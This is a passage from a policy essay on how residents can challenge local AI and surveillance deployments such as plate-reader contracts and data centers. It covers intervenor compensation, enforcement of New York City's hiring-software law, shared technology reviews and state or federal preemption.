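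A city that declines to renew a camera contract takes on much less legal risk than a township that refuses a rezoning. The city is a customer deciding not to buy something, and once the contract has expired the vendor usually has little to sue over. Ending a contract early may be more expensive, depending on its terms. A township that refuses a rezoning is restricting what somebody may do with land, so it has to be ready to defend that decision.

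### Harm, money and the power to refuse

The two kinds of dispute differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say how much any one of them matters.

| | Plate readers | Data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses | Drivers, mostly a little each, and some immigrants a great deal | Neighbours, a lot each, and electricity customers across a region |
| What a refusal involves | A city or sheriff stops buying a service | A local government turns down a developer's request |
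| What the firm can do next | Offer better terms or find other customers | Sue, offer benefits or try another town |
| Opponents' record | 284 of more than 5,000 customers left in 22 months | 20 of about 30 tracked projects blocked or delayed in three months |

In the last row, opponents of data centers appear to have succeeded much more often than opponents of camera contracts, even though data center developers have far more to spend on each dispute than a company defending a $270,000 contract. This is weak evidence for the theory that concentrated harm matters more than money, because the camera figure covers all of a company's customers, while the data center figure covers mostly projects that people had already opposed. If the camera figure counted only contested contracts, the gap would be smaller and might disappear.

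Money and concentrated harm are also hard to separate, because a larger data center is usually worth more to its developer and more harmful to its neighbours. AI companies don't put all their wealth into local fights, either. Leading the Future, a political group that supports rapid AI development, had reportedly raised $125 million, but Tran notes that most messages from such groups concern innovation, regulation and competition with other countries. The groups say little about the electricity bills and water that residents complain about.

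The change in camera disputes over 2026 is probably better evidence. About eight customers a month left Flock between January and May, and 90 left in August. Drivers were no less scattered by then, and Flock hadn't run out of money, so neither theory can explain the increase by itself. Over those months, opponents gained reports of police misuse, allies in both parties and a growing list of places that had already left. Fear of deportation gave some residents a strong reason to act, but it was already driving campaigns in January, well before the sharpest rise.

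Concentrated harm may therefore explain who starts a fight better than it explains who wins. In Columbia, Pflugerville and San Diego, the first objectors had little money compared with Flock, but they won once officials believed the cameras had become a liability. Opponents in Oklahoma City made similar arguments three months before San Diego's vote, after the police had disclosed two cases of misuse by officers, but they lost by two votes.

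These are selected cases, however. Only a full count that includes uncontested decisions could show whether residents with little money win often or mostly choose to fight where they already have a good chance.

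## Design choices that decide who can take part

Opponents of plate readers in Oklahoma City lost in 2026, but they get another vote in 2027 because the new contract lasts only a year. With a five-year contract, they would have had to wait until 2031. A council can usually set terms like this in a few lines of an ordinance or contract, and those terms affect objectors' costs as much as most campaigns do.

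### Who has to act first

The default determines who bears the burden when nobody acts. Scooter permit rules required companies to apply before launching, and the ACLU's model ordinance requires police to stop using a system that the council hasn't approved by a deadline. San Francisco set no such deadline for older systems, and its backlog built up.

An expiry date makes the firm win approval again, and also makes residents who like the service come back to defend it. Expiry dates suit anything a city rents, but they would not suit a data center, because few lenders would finance a $750 million building that a council could close after a year. A county can instead put the date on the permission to build, so that approval lapses if the developer hasn't started within, for example, two years.

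Limits on reapplying protect objectors who have already won. Many American zoning codes make a landowner wait, often for a year, before filing much the same request again. Waiting alone may not deter many repeat attempts. In the invented example, an attempt cost the firm $20,000 and approval was worth $400,000, so the firm had reason to try again unless residents had more than a 95% chance of winning. That threshold seems to be the same after a year's wait. If the firm also had to pay the objectors' $60,000 in costs each time it reapplied, it would give up once their chance of winning passed 80%.

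Proposals change, but a vendor that had fixed a serious security flaw would pay as much to return as one that had fixed nothing. A fair rule would exempt substantially different proposals, but somebody would have to decide what counts as different, and the vendor will have a lawyer there to argue its case.

### How much review each case gets

Hearings use up residents' evenings, so a city that holds one for every device can wear out the people it wants to hear from. San Francisco puts every system it reviews through the same steps. San Jose first sorts systems by risk, according to the San Francisco Controller's Office. San Jose's privacy office considers whether the city will use the information to help people or punish them, how sensitive the data is, and whether people get notice and can consent.

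| | Low risk | Middle risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written plan for using the system | Not required | Required | Required |
| Public involvement | None | Usually comments online | Comments online and meetings in person |
| Who reviews it | Privacy office | Privacy office | Privacy office, city manager's office and city council |

This saves time for volunteers as well as staff. San Francisco's adopted policies and backlog total about 84 files. A volunteer with 100 hours a year could spend 71 minutes on each. If only twelve went to the council, the same volunteer could spend more than eight hours on each.

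San Jose's reports are also more useful to a sceptic. Its 2023 report on gunshot detection classified 270 alerts and found that 64% were real gunshots and 19% were false alarms, with the rest duplicates or unknown. The equivalent report from San Francisco's police gave the number of alerts but did not analyse their accuracy. San Francisco's fire department reported only that its drones had "been used according to policy". But San Jose also had more staff for this work, which may explain the better reports just as well as the tiers do.

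San Francisco's board of supervisors rejected the auditors' advice to adopt tiers, giving two reasons that are hard to reconcile. It said that treating every technology as risky promotes "equity and consistency across departments", but also that the committee running the process already used a risk-based approach in practice.

A better objection is that whoever assigns the tier decides whether residents get a hearing. San Jose lists allocating resources for youth programmes as an example of a beneficial use, but a family whose neighbourhood lost its programme might not consider it beneficial. A city could let fifty residents petition to move a system into the top tier. That would correct some mistakes, though mostly where somebody is organised enough to collect the signatures.

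### Paying people to take part

California's Public Utilities Commission, which sets electricity and gas rates among other things, runs the best-known scheme of intervenor compensation. After taking part in a case, a group can claim the cost of its lawyers and experts if it shows that it represented customers and made a "substantial contribution" to the decision, which doesn't require winning. The utility pays the award and recovers the money through its rates, so the cost of objecting moves from a few donors to millions of customers. This avoids the problem Olson described, because every customer has to contribute.

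The largest recipient is The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a consumer group. It asked for $26.4 million between 2020 and early 2024 and received $24.8 million, according to an Orange County Register article that TURN excerpted. By its own accounting, TURN saved Californians hundreds of millions of dollars over the same period. The money it receives helps pay for 12 lawyers and five policy analysts, who work on about 100 proceedings in a typical year. In May 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission awarded TURN the full $289,380 it had claimed for its part in a case about how quickly utilities connect customers (*Decision Granting Compensation to The Utility Reform Network*, 2026).

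The California Public Utilities Commission's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026) lists 136 claims pending on 3 August. The totals below are the amounts the groups requested, not awards.

| Claimant | Pending claims | Amount requested |
|---|---|---|
| TURN | 25 | $8.0 million |
| Green Power Institute | 17 | $2.2 million |
| Center for Accessible Technology | 22 | $1.7 million |
| Small Business Utility Advocates | 17 | $1.6 million |
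| Everyone else, including one joint claim by TURN | 55 | $6.3 million |

Four groups therefore filed about 60% of the claims. Only one claim was in an individual's name. It was for $288,812 and had been pending since February 2025.

Delays in deciding claims keep small groups out. In its *Report 2012-118 All Recommendation Responses*, the California State Auditor told the commission to find out why it was missing the 75-day legal deadline for deciding claims. In August 2026, 114 of the 136 pending claims were older than that, and the oldest dated from January 2023. The typical wait is probably shorter than these figures suggest, because slow claims stay on the pending list longer. But half of the claims were for $84,000 or more, and few neighbourhood associations could spend that and wait even a year to learn whether they would get it back. The delays don't seem to come from carelessness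 about who qualifies, since the California State Auditor (2013) found that the commission had generally followed the law in making awards.

Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues (2026), in *Powering Participation*, studied these schemes across the country and heard from more than 64 regulators and advocates. They report that repayment after the case shuts out many community groups, tribes and small charities, and that several states are moving towards paying at least part of the money in advance. Two of the paper's authors work for the Environmental Defense Fund, which had nine claims pending in California, worth about $538,000. The Fund has an interest in more generous schemes, though it needs early payment less than a tenants' group does.

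Critics say that the money creates professional objectors who gain from dragging cases out. California's insurance department has a separate scheme, and one group, Consumer Watchdog, received $1.4 million, nearly all of its 2025 awards, according to the Insurance Journal (2026). InsuranceNewsNet's *Rewarding delay* quotes a coalition of business groups as saying that insurance rate reviews take 256 days without an intervenor and 529 with one. Intervenors probably choose the largest and most disputed increases, which would take longer anyway, so they probably don't cause the whole difference. The concentration of awards is harder to dismiss, because a scheme that pays for expertise will tend to pay the people who already have it. That may be acceptable to residents who want a regular intervenor on their side, but it does little for residents whom that intervenor ignores.

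Very little of this money is available for disputes about AI in public places. The same California commission licenses robotaxi passenger services, but Westbrook and colleagues describe its compensation as covering electricity, gas, water and telecommunications. The Center for Accessible Technology, a disability group, can claim for its work on electricity rates, but presumably not for asking the commission to require more wheelchair-accessible robotaxis. New York's scheme covers only decisions on where to put energy projects. Data centers are a partial exception, since a utility commission may decide who pays for the power lines they need. A household could then get paid representation in a dispute over its electricity bill, but not over the data center's noise.

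**Advice before the decision**

The federal Superfund programme, which cleans up toxic waste sites, pays for help earlier. Since 1986 the Environmental Protection Agency has been able to give a community group near a site a technical assistance grant, usually up to $50,000 at first, to hire an independent adviser. The adviser reads the government's studies and explains them to residents while they can still comment. The group normally contributes a fifth of the project's cost, which is $12,500 alongside a full $50,000 grant. It can contribute volunteers' time instead of cash, which would be 500 hours at $25 an hour.

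The grant pays for the work of understanding a proposal, which volunteers did in Dunwoody. A group may not spend it on a lawsuit or on collecting new data, so an adviser who thinks the soil tests were inadequate can say so, but the grant can't fund better ones. The group must also incorporate and handle federal paperwork, and only one group per site can hold the grant at a time, even where neighbours disagree.

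A county could ask a data center developer to pay a similar sum for an adviser whom residents choose. On a $750 million project, $50,000 is less than 0.01 percent of the cost. Spending that much makes no sense for a camera contract worth $15,000 a year, unless many towns share the adviser.

### When enforcement waits for complaints

New York City's Local Law 144 is a strict rule on AI that few people have used. It covers software that employers use to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion. Each year the employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the software. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, which invites the public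 to report violations.

Hardly anyone complained to the department under New York City's Local Law 144. It had received no complaints by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Mayuga (2025), then the department's commissioner, told the city council in June 2025 that it had not received a significant number. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, puts the total at two in two years.

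In an audit published in December 2025, New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, checked whether there were only two complaints because employers were obeying the law. The city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same 32, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Nobody had yet proved these violations. All 32 companies had published a bias audit, so they were probably among the more careful employers. The comparison leaves out any company that used the software and published nothing.

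The auditors also tried to complain through 311, the city's general helpline, but 75% of their calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

Better call handling would fix only part of this, because rejected applicants rarely know there is anything to complain about. Hilke Schellmann, who studies hiring software, told Columbia News Service that applicants get a rejection or hear nothing at all. The law also applies only if the employer relies on the software alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Applicants can look for a published audit, but they can't see how the employer weighed the score. They should at least learn about the software from the required notice, but an employer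 that ignores the law can skip the notice too.

How strongly the fines deter employers depends on the chance of paying them. At up to $1,500 a day, a single violation could cost $547,500 over a year. Suppose an audit costs $20,000. An employer that cares only about money should buy one if its chance of getting caught is above about 4%. But if 2,000 employers use such software and the city fines one of them a year, the expected penalty is about $274 per employer.

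The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up ways of finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully what the auditors had found. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but such evidence is difficult to find without investigating. Timko and Schmidt, who report this response, work for a consultancy that employers hire for bias audits, so they have some interest in stricter enforcement.

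That refusal may already be out of date. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to companies from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has since gained a larger budget, more staff, a research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. Inspecting employers without waiting for a complaint would help applicants more than any improvement to the helpline. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) similarly concludes that structured reviews are often the only way to detect violations.

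Other states are borrowing from the law selectively. From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to name the tool, its purpose and the data it uses, but not to commission a bias audit, according to Cunningham and Witt. An earlier version of the bill would have made employers give the main reasons for rejecting someone. That requirement would have told applicants the most, but legislators dropped it.

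Drivers who pass a plate reader are no better placed to complain than job applicants, so a city can't rely on them to report misuse.

### Who can enforce the rules, and what they can win

A private right of action lets residents sue when officials won't act, but it can be slow. Under San Francisco's surveillance ordinance, the city must pay the court costs of people who sue over a violation it hasn't fixed. In June 2023 Secure Justice, Brian Hofer's group, wrote to the police about missing policies. The group began legal action in July 2024, and auditors still reported a backlog in October 2025.

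Whether lawyers take a case depends on what they expect to be paid. The Detroit residents' case might have cost a private client $150,000, on the earlier assumption of 500 hours at $300 an hour. Suppose the residents have a 60% chance of winning, and the city must pay their lawyers if they do. The lawyers can then expect an average of $90,000 for $150,000 of work, and would need to recover $500 an hour when they win to break even. A fee clause by itself therefore attracts lawyers mainly to cases they are nearly sure of winning. Donors to legal charities cover the shortfall in riskier cases. A fixed penalty for each violation, like the one in Berkeley's rent software law, can also make up for the risk.

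Winning a challenge achieves little without a remedy, as Detroit's residents found. An ordinance could void any contract the city signs without publishing the required report. The vendor would then risk losing its money, so it would have good reason to check the city's website for the report before signing. It would in effect monitor the city for residents, at no charge to them, using its own lawyers, calendar and access to the officials involved.

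Under California's open meetings law, a resident can ask a court to void a council's decision after giving the council a chance to correct it. But the court must usually let a contract stand if the contractor relied on it in good faith. A surveillance ordinance would have to narrow that exception, or most vendors could use it.

Voiding contracts is a blunt remedy. A town could lose a system that helps ambulances reach gunshot victims because a clerk posted a document two days late, and a losing bidder might sue to serve its own interests. Vendors would probably also raise their prices to cover the risk. A city could instead suspend payments until it had published the report and held the hearing again. The vendor would still want the city to follow the rules, and the system could keep running.

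### Reviewing a system once for many towns

Flock sells much the same product to thousands of agencies, so a second town that reviews the product's security mostly repeats the first town's work. If each of the 200 invented towns paid $30,000 for an independent review, the total would be $6 million. One shared review at $200,000, plus $5,000 per town to cover local details, would cost $1.2 million.

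Governments have begun to do some of this. In 2023, San Jose started the GovAI Coalition, through which public agencies share policy templates and a standard fact sheet for vendors to complete. GovRAMP, formerly StateRAMP, checks the security of cloud services so that state and local governments don't each have to. Both mainly save officials work. Residents benefit if the town must publish the shared review before it votes, because an objector in a small town can then start with an expert's findings.

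A fact sheet is only as reliable as the vendor who fills it in, and a mistake in a shared review affects every town that relies on it. Vendors would also lobby hardest wherever the review takes place. Sharing reviews saves work for vendors as well as objectors, so a firm with one favourable assessment could get through 200 councils faster than it does now, perhaps before objectors had read the assessment.

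Towns can share findings on whether a camera misreads plates and whether the vendor can open the footage, because those facts are the same in every town. Each council can still decide for itself whether to have cameras and how long to keep the records. A single approval covering both the findings and these decisions would save more money but take away each town's vote.

### Which level of government should decide

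These mechanisms can exist at any level, but the level affects how much a resident with no money has to do.

| Arrangement | What the resident has to do | What somebody else does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local opt-in | Notice the proposal and persuade a council majority | The firm has to ask each town | The council approves it before anyone notices |
| State approval with local input | Follow a technical case and comment in writing | State staff examine the firm | Officials hear the town and overrule it |
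| Floor | Nothing for the minimum, and a local campaign for more | A regulator enforces the minimum | The minimum is weak, or nobody checks |
| Ceiling | Trust the regulator, or campaign across the whole state | A regulator enforces one rule | The town has no power to fix a bad rule |

*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that AI regulation should come "closer to home" because AI will affect everyone. It notes that Americans trust their state and local governments more than the federal one. But it cites a Texas hearing, held at 11 p.m. in a nearly empty chamber, where a woman asked whether there would be an opportunity to weigh in. When the mayor said she was doing so now, she asked whether it was "with any power".

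State approval requires residents to master a technical case in a distant city, but California's utility cases suggest that money can make up for the distance. TURN's awards averaged roughly $6 million a year, or about 16 cents for each person in the state, and with that money it appears in 100 proceedings. Residents of the 200 hypothetical towns spent $12 million, or $1 each, to campaign once in each town. But a state that moves decisions to a commission without paying anyone to object takes away residents' cheap vote in the town without replacing it.

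A minimum standard requires the least effort from people who never hear about the dispute, because it protects them without their having to attend anything. An active town can still demand more. The standard works only if the regulator inspects without waiting for complaints.

A ceiling removes the local veto, and the burden falls on people in towns where the rule turns out badly. They would have to persuade legislators from the rest of the state to change it, as Austin's voters would have had to after Texas overrode them on ride-hailing.

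### What Congress and the states leave to cities

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models, none of which had become law. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer.

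These proposals would change little for local councils. A town could still reject plate readers or a data center, but it would get no new help in examining them, because the regulator would deal with the companies that build the largest models, not with towns. The SELF DRIVE Act would affect towns more directly by overriding local robotaxi bans.

Anthropic, one of the companies that build those models, has circulated a bill that would override some state laws. After Politico published the bill in October, the company said the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The wording matters to cities because courts generally treat local ordinances like state laws when deciding whether federal law displaces them. A vague clause can leave a town's rule in force but expensive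 to defend. In 1991 a Wisconsin town kept its pesticide permit rule only after the case reached the US Supreme Court, which held that Congress hadn't clearly taken away the town's power to regulate.

Some states already limit cities more than these federal proposals would. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, overrides local rules on the use of AI systems. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. Residents can file complaints but can't sue, and this kind of enforcement worked poorly in New York.

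The act doesn't appear to force a city to buy anything. Pflugerville ended its camera contract nearly eight months after the act took effect. It is less clear whether a Texas city could pass a full surveillance oversight ordinance. The city would be instructing its own police, but the ordinance would also be a local rule on the use of AI, and a vendor or police union could ask a court to strike it down.

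Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, protects the private ownership and use of computing equipment. A government that restricts either must show that the restriction is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is about the hardest test in American law. The act does little for a camera vendor, because it doesn't entitle anyone to a city contract. A data center developer could gain much more. The act counts preventing nuisances from data centers as a compelling interest, so a county could probably still limit their noise. A county that banned data centers outright would have a weaker case, and it would have to pay lawyers to defend the ban even if its case was good.
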